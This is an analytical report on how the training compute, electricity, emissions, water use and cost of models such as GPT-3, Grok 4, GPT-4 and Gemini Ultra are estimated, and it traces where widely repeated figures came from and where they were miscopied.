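| Compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | OpenAI calculated and published it |
| Speed per chip | 24.6 trillion FLOP/s | OpenAI measured it |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 330 watts | OpenAI measured it |
| Building overhead | 1.10 | OpenAI reported it privately |
| Rental price | About $1.48 an hour | Lambda assumed it |
| Carbon per kilowatt-hour | 0.429 kg | Patterson and colleagues assumed the US average |
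| Water per kilowatt-hour | About 4.2 litres in total | Li and colleagues assumed typical US conditions |

### From peak power to energy

Few developers share measurements as OpenAI did. When Epoch AI knows which chips trained a model and how many there were, it calculates the power they drew:

power = building overhead × server overhead × rated power per chip × number of chips

For 100,000 H100s in 2025 this gives

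1.08 × 1.82 × 700 watts × 100,000 = 137.6 million watts

The server overhead of 1.82 comes from an NVIDIA server with eight H100s. The server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, the chips account for 5.6 of those, and 10.2 ÷ 5.6 is 1.82. Both numbers are maximums, so the formula gives peak draw, which matters when building a power supply.

Energy is power multiplied by time, and the formula has no time in it. Chips also spend part of a training run below their maximum. Epoch AI puts the average draw at about three-quarters of the peak, judging from actual power readings. If the 100,000 chips ran for 2,460 hours, or a little over 102 days, they would use

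137.6 million watts × 2,460 hours × 0.75 = 254 gigawatt-hours

Stanford HAI charts peak power draw during training and notes that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth each needed more than 100 million watts. Calculating the energy used also requires knowing how long the training lasted.

GPT-3 can be used to test the method because OpenAI measured its power. Using the V100's rated 300 watts and a building overhead of about 1.12, which Epoch AI's rule gives for 2020, the formula yields 2,180 megawatt-hours at peak power and 1,630 after the reduction to three-quarters. The reduced figure is still 27% above the 1,287 megawatt-hours derived from OpenAI's data. For most recent models, the uncertainty about chip-hours is much larger than this error.

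### Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant. At 30 to 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 246 million hours would amount to between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

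The electricity estimate multiplies the hours by the chip's rated power, two overheads and the three-quarters:

246 million × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 315 gigawatt-hours

The published figure is 310 gigawatt-hours. This calculation uses higher overheads than the general formula, with 2.03 instead of 1.82 for equipment such as network switches and 1.2 instead of 1.08 for the building. The example of 100,000 chips above has the same number of chip-hours but came to 254 gigawatt-hours. Both sets of overheads come from one organisation, and switching from the lower set to the higher raises the result by 24%.

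To estimate carbon emissions, Epoch AI assumed that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis ran on natural gas and emitted 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. This gives 154,000 tonnes, which the page's summary rounds to 150,000. The rate is typical of large, efficient gas plants, but Colossus relied mainly on mobile turbines. These usually burn more gas for the same electricity, so the real emissions per kilowatt-hour were probably higher.

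The water estimate of 754 million litres has two parts. Gas power accounts for about 188 million litres, at 158 gallons per megawatt-hour over its whole supply chain. The data centre accounts for the other 566 million, at an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. The industry normally states cooling water per kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment, excluding the building's own electricity use. If the 1.8 figure follows that convention, the data centre's share should be about 472 million litres, because the 315 gigawatt-hours already include the building's electricity.

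The cost estimate of $490 million looks better supported, since two methods gave the same answer. One multiplied the chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.90 to $2.20. The other spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added electricity, which at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour is about a twelfth of the total. Their agreement suggests the rental price is reasonable, but it doesn't confirm the 246 million hours, because both methods depend on how much chip time the run took.

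All these figures cover only the final training run. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, according to Epoch AI, so developing Grok 4 probably took far more resources.

### Why Stanford's carbon figure is half as large

Stanford HAI estimates Grok 4's emissions at 72,816 tonnes, while Epoch AI estimates 154,000. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* attributes the higher figure to the gas turbines at Colossus. But by the article's own figure, gas emits only about 1.3 times as much as the average American grid, which is too little to explain a 2.1-fold difference between the estimates.

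Another explanation fits the arithmetic. Stanford's 72,816 tonnes is exactly 246 million times 0.296 kilograms, and its 59,200 tonnes for Grok 3 is 200 million times the same number. According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI takes chip-hours from Epoch AI's database or developers' papers, so it almost certainly used the same 246 million hours. The appendix also states that the team entered the older A100 chip in place of the H100. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 400 watts, so 0.296 kilograms an hour implies 0.74 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

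| Assumption | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million (inferred) |
| Rated power per chip | 700 watts | 400 watts |
| Server and network overhead | 2.03 | None |
| Building overhead | 1.2 | None |
| Average draw as a share of peak | 0.75 | 1 |
| Electricity | 315 GWh | 98 GWh (inferred) |
| Carbon per kilowatt-hour | 0.49 kg | 0.74 kg (inferred) |
| Emissions | 154,000 tonnes | 72,816 tonnes |

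On this reading, the power source narrows the gap between the estimates. Stanford's implied emissions rate is 50% higher than the rate for gas, and at the gas rate of 0.49 its figure would fall to about 48,000 tonnes. Both estimates use the same number of hours, so the length of the run doesn't explain the gap. They differ because Stanford's counts a smaller chip and none of the equipment around it.

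Substituting the A100 for the H100 without changing the number of hours is hard to defend, because an A100 is about a third as fast and the same training would have taken roughly three times as many chip-hours. Epoch AI's figure is the better of the two estimates for Grok 4, but if xAI trained for half as many hours as Epoch AI assumed, both are twice as high as they should be.

### Comparisons and copies

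Other writers introduced new errors when they repeated the figures for Grok 4. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, gave emissions of about 140,000 tonnes. Both Mezha and AlgeriaTech described all 750 million litres of water as cooling water, though a quarter of it was for producing gas power. Mezha also wrote that the data centres consume "hundreds of millions of kW", which confuses power with energy. Even 100 million kilowatts would be more than three times the 29.6 million that Stanford HAI estimates for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

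Some of the confusion starts with the estimators' own comparisons. Epoch AI equates Grok 4's training with the energy needed to power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. This comparison uses total US energy consumption per person, about 81,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which includes petrol, heating fuel and industry. Most readers will think of electricity, of which Americans use roughly 12,000 kilowatt-hours each. Counting only electricity, the town would have about 26,000 people.

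Stanford HAI writes that Grok 4's emissions are more than the 63 tons an average car emits over its lifetime; they are more than a thousand times as high. The 63 tons are the 126,000 pounds from the 2019 "five cars" paper, converted into American short tons of 2,000 pounds. The same chart shows Llama 3.1 405B at 8,930 tons, which is Meta's own figure in metric tonnes. A short ton is 9% lighter than a tonne, so mixing the units makes little difference here, but anyone who copies the 63 as tonnes will overstate the car's emissions.

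### Using an old model's figures for a new one

In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley complains that articles on AI's footprint cited statistics about an old, little-used model five years later, and that people still share them to make points about current chatbots. GPT-3's figures are easy to reuse in the same way because they are unusually complete. The table lists them beside the estimates for Grok 4.

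| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 | 800 to 1,400 |
| Chip-hours | 3.5 million (V100) | 246 million (H100) | 69 |
| Rental cost | $4.6 million | $490 million | 107 |
| Electricity | 1,287 MWh | 310,000 MWh | 241 |
| Emissions | 552 tonnes | 154,000 tonnes | 279 |
| Water, with power generation | 5.4 million litres | 754 million litres | 140 |

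Using GPT-3's electricity figure for a model like Grok 4 would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 240. Scaling the figure up in proportion to compute would give one that is too high by a factor of 3 to 6, because newer chips do more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour. Cost and water use each grow at a different rate from electricity use, because they also depend on rental prices and on where the electricity comes from. Estimates for a new model therefore have to be calculated from its own chip-hours, which are unknown for most commercial models.

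### What developers report themselves

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their own figures, but few do. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with too little information even for an outside estimate. Models with this little information accounted for 84% of language-model use in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models.

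Reported figures may be calculated rather than measured. The largest reported figure in Luccioni and colleagues' comparison is 3,500 megawatt-hours for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025. That is exactly 700 watts multiplied by the 5 million H100-hours listed on Meta's model card. The figure therefore covers the chips at their rated power, as Meta's did for Llama 3.1, and leaves out the rest of the servers and the building.

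Grok 4's figure of 310 gigawatt-hours is 89 times Scout's 3.5, but xAI used only about 49 times as many chip-hours, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. The rest of the difference comes from overheads that Epoch AI counted for Grok 4 and Meta did not count for Scout. With Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4, Scout's figure would be about 6.4 gigawatt-hours.

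## GPT-4 and the figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the details it had published for GPT-3. The GPT-4 Technical Report does not give the model's parameter count, number of training tokens, hardware or training compute. The usual figure for its training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (nearly 70 times GPT-3's), comes from anonymous sources, and nobody without access to OpenAI's records can confirm it. Other estimates of compute, cost and electricity now depend on this figure.

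### A bank's guess about a different model

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley wrote a note about NVIDIA's sales prospects. *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) quotes their belief that "GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip NVIDIA sells for AI training.) The analysts valued this hardware at about $225 million, or $9,000 per chip. The quoted passage doesn't name the chip model or explain why the analysts believed this.

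Those chips cannot have been training GPT-4, because OpenAI later said it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Other writers soon attached the number to the wrong model. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that "the current model of ChatGPT" was training on around 25,000 chips, and printed the analysts' sentence about GPT 5 directly underneath.

Online commenters then used the number for GPT-4. One assumed 25,000 A100s, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, running for 90 days at half of roughly 300 trillion FLOP/s:

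25,000 × 300 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is within 40% of the figure usually cited today. The only input specific to OpenAI's hardware was the chip count, which the bank had given for a different model.

### The leak of July 2023

Rumours about GPT-4's design reached the press in June 2023. George Hotz, who founded the driving-software company Comma.ai, claimed that the model was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported the claim along with a reply from Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch. Chintala said he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud. If so, several people repeating the rumour could all have heard it from one person.

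On 10 July 2023, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", but named none. The free part of the article describes a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters. The detailed figures were available only to paying subscribers.

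By the next day, a summary was circulating on Twitter and on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Many people who quote the figures have probably seen only a copy of this summary, such as the forum post *GPT-4’s details are leaked*. It gives these numbers:

- The model has about 1.8 trillion parameters, made up of 16 experts with 111 billion each and 55 billion that all tokens share.
- Each token passes through two experts, so about 280 billion parameters are active.
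- OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes over the text and four over the code.
- The training ran on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32 to 36%.
- The training compute was about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.
- At $1 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $63 million.

The summary's writer added opinions to the material from the SemiAnalysis article, including a theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. The summary also gives the computation for one token as 560 "TFLOPs", or trillions of operations. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion, so the unit is a thousand times too large.

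According to The Decoder, the SemiAnalysis report confirmed most of what Hotz and others had shared. Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion parameters is close to the report's 1.83 trillion. But training compute depends on the number of active parameters, which can differ widely between the two versions. With 13 trillion tokens, one active expert of 220 billion parameters would mean 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and two would mean 3.4 × 10^25, before counting any shared parameters. Hotz's rumour therefore offers little support for the compute figure, even if his total was right.

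### Two calculations from one leak

The leaked summary contains enough numbers for both of the standard methods. Operation counting gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method, with 95 days and 34% as the midpoints of the leaked ranges and the A100's rated 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

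With the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints, the second result would lie between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25.

The match shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other, because the model size, token count, number of chips, training days and utilisation all come from the same leak. A well-informed source would produce consistent numbers, but so would someone who guessed some of them and calculated the rest.

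The leaked utilisation of 32 to 36% looks as if it was calculated from the total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.74 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 6.07 × 10^25 in 90. Dividing the total by these gives 31.9% and 35.4%, very close to the leaked range. If someone calculated the utilisation this way, multiplying it by the hardware's full-speed output would return the total they started with, whatever that total was.

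A later SemiAnalysis article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), supports this reading. It repeats the 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days, but puts the number of A100s at about 20,000. With a fifth fewer chips at 34% utilisation, the total should have fallen to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The unchanged total implies a utilisation of 40 to 44%. The compute figure probably never depended on the chip count. It more likely came from counting operations, because two experts of 111 billion parameters each and the shared 55 billion make 277 billion active parameters, and at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training on 13 trillion tokens takes 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP.

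The figure also leaves out some of the computation. According to the summary, after the text-only pretraining, OpenAI trained the model on about 2 trillion more tokens to handle images. If that stage trained the whole model, it added about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16%. The summary also lists frequent failures, which forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy, as one cause of the low utilisation. Operation counting excludes any arithmetic that the chips had to repeat after these restarts.

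Using the total of 1.8 trillion parameters instead of the active ones would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times too high.

### Evidence from outside the leak

Microsoft confirmed the general scale before the leak. TechSpot's *ChatGPT was made possible thanks to tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs*, citing Bloomberg, describes a supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI from A100s. Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie put its cost above several hundred million dollars. The article links the machine to ChatGPT in general but doesn't say how many chips trained GPT-4.

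This evidence alone is enough for an estimate. If OpenAI used between 10,000 and 30,000 A100s for two to six months, at a utilisation of 30 to 50%, training took between 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The leaked figure falls near the middle of this range, but the top of the range is 15 times the bottom, so many other figures would too.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closer to confirming the details in March 2024. In the transcript *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he says OpenAI's latest model has about 1.8 trillion parameters and took 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations to train, which is 3 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. He adds "per second", but he then divides the figure by a chip's speed to get the training time, which only works if the figure is a total. Later, he says a GPT model of the same size "apparently" took three to five months to train on 25,000 chips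 of the A100's generation.

NVIDIA sold the chips, so Huang could easily have known how many OpenAI used. But he spoke eight months after the leak, and two of his numbers, the 1.8 trillion parameters and the 25,000 chips, were already public. His "apparently" also suggests that he was passing on something he had heard. He wasn't just repeating the leaked summary, though, because his training time is longer and his compute is 1.4 to 2.3 times as high. 25,000 A100s would need a utilisation of about 49% to perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, or 5 × 10^25 in five. His remarks make the order of magnitude more credible, but weaken the case for 2.15 × 10^25 over, say, 3.5 × 10^25.

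The performance of later models suggests a similar scale. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, trained with a well-documented 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was comparable in quality to GPT-4. GPT-4's compute would be lower than Llama's to the extent that a mixture-of-experts model generally needs less compute than a dense one for the same quality, but higher to the extent that training methods improved in the two years between the models. Neither effect is known precisely enough to estimate GPT-4's compute to two significant digits.

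OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, according to Cutter, a technology consultancy. The leaked chip count and training time amount to 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at $1.75 per chip-hour. That price was plausible at the time, so Altman's figure is consistent with the leak. But it would be equally consistent with a run half as large if he was including experiments and salaries.

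All of this makes a figure below 5 × 10^24 or above 10^26 unlikely. Only the leak narrows it to 2 × 10^25.

### From "Speculative" to a plain number

Epoch AI's entry for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In *37*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2024), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that some information about models like GPT-4 eventually leaks, and that "unconfirmed rumors" can sometimes give an approximate picture. He regretted that the leading companies had become less willing to share the details.

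Epoch AI based its estimate on "secondhand reporting" about hardware and training time, but its methods page doesn't name the source. If the source was SemiAnalysis, the estimate is a recalculation of the leak and adds no evidence. If it was the earlier talk of 25,000 chips, the estimate rests partly on a number that Morgan Stanley had given for another model. Either way, the estimate's closeness to SemiAnalysis's 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP is weak confirmation.

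The page labels the estimate Speculative, which gives it a 90% range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The label is probably too cautious, since the bottom of the range is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to reconcile with training on tens of thousands of newer chips.

However, Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The list has three grades, including a lower one, "Speculative", which Epoch gives to models such as Claude Opus 4. A reader who sees only the list would conclude that GPT-4's figure is better than speculative. The list includes no numerical range next to the label.

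People drop most of the caution when they use the number. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* keeps some of it, with "likely around 2e25 FLOP". Before the model existed, Tamay (2022) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus to predict its compute, in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. Metaculus needed a single answer to settle the question, and in October 2023 it used 2.1 × 10^25. The community forecast was 1.3 × 10^25, which is too low by a factor of 1.6, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the answer itself.

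In December 2025, Lee (2025) used the estimate as a unit of measurement in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, written for Epoch AI. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. The article gives no uncertainty for either the compute or the leaked training time. If GPT-4 took three times as much compute as estimated, the centre could do about 8 such runs a month, and if it took a third as much, 69. The comparison shows how fast data centres have grown, but the figure of 23 looks more certain than it is.

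| Where the figure appears | Value in FLOP | Uncertainty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's methods page | Not repeated there | Speculative (within about 31x) |
| Epoch AI's list of large models | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* | 2 × 10^25 | "likely around" |
| Patel and Nishball | 2.15 × 10^25 | "~" |
| Metaculus question | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Lee's data-centre comparison | Used as a unit | None |

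### Models measured against GPT-4

The start-up Inflection AI reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP from its own GPT-4 figure, but entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead. Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for the previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much because it did better on a range of tests.

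The two entries on the list are therefore inconsistent with the 40% figure. If Inflection-2.5 took 10^25 FLOP and that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than the list gives for it. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, but it shows that the estimators had to choose which statement to believe.

It's also unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute. Its investors included Microsoft and NVIDIA, so it may have had better information than the public. Or it may have got the 40% by dividing its own compute by the published estimate for GPT-4. In that case, multiplying the 40% by the same estimate gives the correct figure for Inflection's compute even if the estimate is wrong, but the 40% is not evidence about GPT-4's compute.

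For Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, Epoch AI inferred 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores. Epoch also describes the model as "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4", but gives no source for this on the list. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain, and a correction to it would be a reason to revise the Claude 3 Opus figure. The comparison with GPT-4 also appears in the notes on Claude Opus 4, two model generations later.

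Epoch AI also used GPT-4 to find candidates for the list, by looking for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It describes these three as "known" to exceed 10^25 FLOP, although only Inflection had reported its model's training compute. An error in GPT-4's figure would do limited harm here. If GPT-4 was the weakest of the three and used less than 10^25 FLOP, the search would have picked up some extra candidates, but Epoch estimated each candidate's compute separately afterwards.

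### What GPT-4 cost

Published cost figures for GPT-4 range from about $40 million to more than $100 million, but they measure different quantities.

The $63 million in the leaked summary is the rent for the final training run at an assumed $1 per A100-hour, which implies 63 million chip-hours. The summary also gives 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days, which comes to only 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so the cost doesn't quite match the rest of the leak. The low hourly rate is similar to the discounted long-term rate that Lambda assumed for GPT-3.

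Stanford HAI's 2024 *AI Index* puts GPT-4's training cost at $78 million, based on estimated cloud rental prices. If it assumed 57 million chip-hours, the rate was $1.37 per chip-hour, and the $63 million and $78 million figures cover nearly the same amount of computing at different prices.

Researchers at Epoch AI arrived at about $40 million in 2024 by calculating the amortised cost, which is the run's share of the hardware's purchase price plus electricity. Suppose an A100 costs $15,000 and the chips make up 70% of the price of a cluster, with servers and networking making up the rest:

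25,000 × $15,000 ÷ 0.7 = $536 million for the cluster

95 days ÷ 4 years = 6.5%

$536 million × 0.065 = $35 million

Adding two or three million dollars for electricity brings the total close to Epoch's estimate. Rent is higher because it also covers the owner's building, staff, idle chips and profit. For Grok 4, rent and amortised cost were about equal, but for GPT-4 the market rent is nearly twice the amortised cost. Cost figures for two models are therefore comparable only if both were calculated the same way.

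In this example, the cluster would have cost more than half a billion dollars, so no company could have trained GPT-4 for $40 million without already having the machines. The cluster's cost is in line with Guthrie's "several hundred million". Morgan Stanley's figure of $225 million for the same number of chips is lower mainly because it implies $9,000 per chip.

Altman's "more than $100 million" came without a breakdown. It may include experiments, failed runs and salaries, so it doesn't contradict any of the lower figures. Many writers have dropped the "more than". Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* lists GPT-3 at $4 million and GPT-4 at $100 million, after warning that all its numbers are very rough. The GPT-3 figure is close to Lambda's figure for renting the hardware for one training run, while the GPT-4 figure is a minimum for an unknown set of expenses, so the 25-fold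 increase compares two different kinds of cost.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $40 million | The share of the hardware's life that the final run used up, plus electricity |
| $63 million | Rent for the final run at an assumed $1 per chip-hour |
| $78 million | Rent for the final run at estimated market rates |
| More than $100 million | Not specified by Altman |
| About $540 million | Buying the whole cluster, on the assumptions above |

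The leaked summary also estimates that repeating the training in mid-2023 on 8,192 H100s, at $2 an hour each, would have cost $21.5 million. Inspire2Rise, a technology blog, misreported this estimate as the actual cost. It swapped the two chips, claiming that training on H100s would have cost $63 million and that OpenAI chose A100s to reduce the cost to $21.5 million.

### The claim of 50 gigawatt-hours

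Articles on AI's energy use often state that training GPT-4 took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A typical blog post, *The Hidden Cost of LLMs* (2025), gives 52,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power 6,000 homes for a year. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a measurement, and it's unclear who first calculated the number. The inputs to the calculation are easier to identify, because the post also mentions 25,000 A100s running for 90 days.

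NVIDIA's server for the A100 holds eight chips and draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. *The Cost of Inference*, an article on the energy that ChatGPT uses to answer questions, combines that power with a building overhead of 1.2 for Microsoft's data centres. Applying the same two inputs to the leaked chip count and training time gives

25,000 ÷ 8 × 6.5 kilowatts × 2,160 hours × 1.2 = 52,650 megawatt-hours

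An overhead of 1.18 would give 51,800, which rounds to the blog's figure. The estimate of 50 gigawatt-hours therefore almost certainly also comes from the 2023 leak, with the leaked figures multiplied by the maximum power of a server.

That maximum makes the claim too high even if the leak is accurate. Assuming Epoch AI's overheads, a rated 400 watts per A100 and an average draw of three-quarters of the peak, 25,000 chips would use 32 gigawatt-hours in 90 days or 36 in 100 days. The 20,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's later article would use 26 to 29 gigawatt-hours over the same periods.

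GPT-3 offers another check, because OpenAI measured its power use. If the leak is right, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Its A100s did roughly 3.2 times as much useful arithmetic per watt as GPT-3's chips. Multiplying GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours by 70 and dividing by 3.2 gives about 28 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4.

Huang's keynote implies a somewhat higher figure. He estimated that training the 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 8,000 H100s would need 15 megawatts for 90 days, or 32 gigawatt-hours, and A100s would need more because they are less efficient. But he assumed more compute than in the leak, and 15 megawatts is probably the peak power a data centre would have to provide for the chips. About 30 gigawatt-hours is a reasonable estimate for the A100s, though it is also subject to all the uncertainty in the leak.

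Cutter cites a rough calculation that energy could account for almost $10 million of GPT-4's cost. Even if training used 52 gigawatt-hours, electricity would have to cost 19 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure, which is near the top of the range Epoch AI considered for Grok 4. At 30 gigawatt-hours and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be $2.4 million.

A figure can be reproducible without being accurate. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* examined a claim about the energy used by a short conversation with GPT-4. It reproduced the published values by following an online calculator's assumptions, but noted that OpenAI had released too little data to show how close those values were to reality.

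Baeldung, a site for programmers, says training GPT-4 took only 1,750 megawatt-hours, a thirtieth of the usual claim and 36% more than GPT-3. It compares GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with 280 billion for GPT-4, which in the leak is only the number active for each token. The comparison also leaves out the training data, which the leak puts at 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, 43 times as many as GPT-3 processed, with more parameters used for each one.

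## Gemini Ultra and other models estimated from benchmark scores

Most of OpenAI's competitors also keep their training details private, and few of their models have had a leak as detailed as GPT-4's. They do publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so when Epoch AI lacks better information, it estimates compute from these scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Its figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from benchmark scores. Its figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which many articles say cost $191 million to train, is partly based on them too.

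### From a test score to a compute figure

The method has four steps:

1. Collect test scores for the model in question and for models with known compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 family.
2. For each test, fit a curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

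The curve relating benchmark scores to training compute is S-shaped, because weak models score close to chance and strong ones close to the maximum. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* describes the lower part of this curve for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score barely above chance. Above that, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

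Suppose a test has four answers to choose from, so that guessing earns 25%. One known model scores 70% with 10^24 FLOP and another scores 82% with 10^25. The S-curve through those two points, rearranged to give compute, is

log10(compute) = 23.46 + 1.338 × ln((score − 25) ÷ (100 − score))

A score of 86% then implies 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and 90% implies 9.2 × 10^25. Four extra points more than triple the estimate because very different amounts of compute give almost the same score near the top of the curve. Even on the steeper part, where the score rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, getting about seven more of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right doubles the estimate.

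Taking the median limits the effect of one unusual test, but it can't correct for a model that uses its compute more efficiently on every test. Epoch AI expected the closed models of 2024 to be more efficient than Llama 3, so it fitted the curves only to models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family.

### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI tested the method by removing one model with known compute at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the removed model's compute from its benchmark scores. In one round it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

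| Model held out | Known FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, removed alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B, removed with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
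| Llama 3 70B, removed with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, removed with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and on average (geometric mean) the estimates were 1.4 times the known compute. Epoch AI uses the method to find models above 10^25 FLOP, but the estimates wrongly put two of the test models above that level.

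The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 had the largest error, probably in large part because it is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that needs less compute. Estimates for closed models that use this design may be too high for the same reason. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B also depended on which other models remained in the data. It was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI removed only that model and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the smaller Llama models were missing too.

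The test covers only six models from three developers, all of them open models. Nobody can check how well the method works on the closed models Epoch AI needs it for.

### Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with results on 32 benchmarks but no compute figure. Epoch AI lists it at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice its figure for GPT-4, and grades the estimate "Low-precision". The estimate combines benchmark scores with clues about the hardware.

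Google had disclosed that it trained the model on TPUv4 chips, in groups of 4,096 spread over several data centres. Epoch AI's working notes cite two reports of the number of chips. SemiAnalysis suggested 14 groups, or 57,344 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported 77,000, but that was the number Google had gathered for the whole Gemini project, which included smaller models. A TPUv4 has a rated speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the lower number gives

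57,344 × 275 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP per month

and the higher number gives 2.2 × 10^25.

Google hasn't said how long training took. The text of Epoch AI's notes assumed three to six months, but the calculation code allowed one to six. The code's range gave a hardware-based estimate of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the range in the text would have given about 10^26. If training took at least three months, even the smaller number of chips at 40% utilisation would have performed 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the published figure at the bottom of the plausible range. Epoch AI's own figure was reportedly 9 × 10^25 FLOP as late as February 2024.

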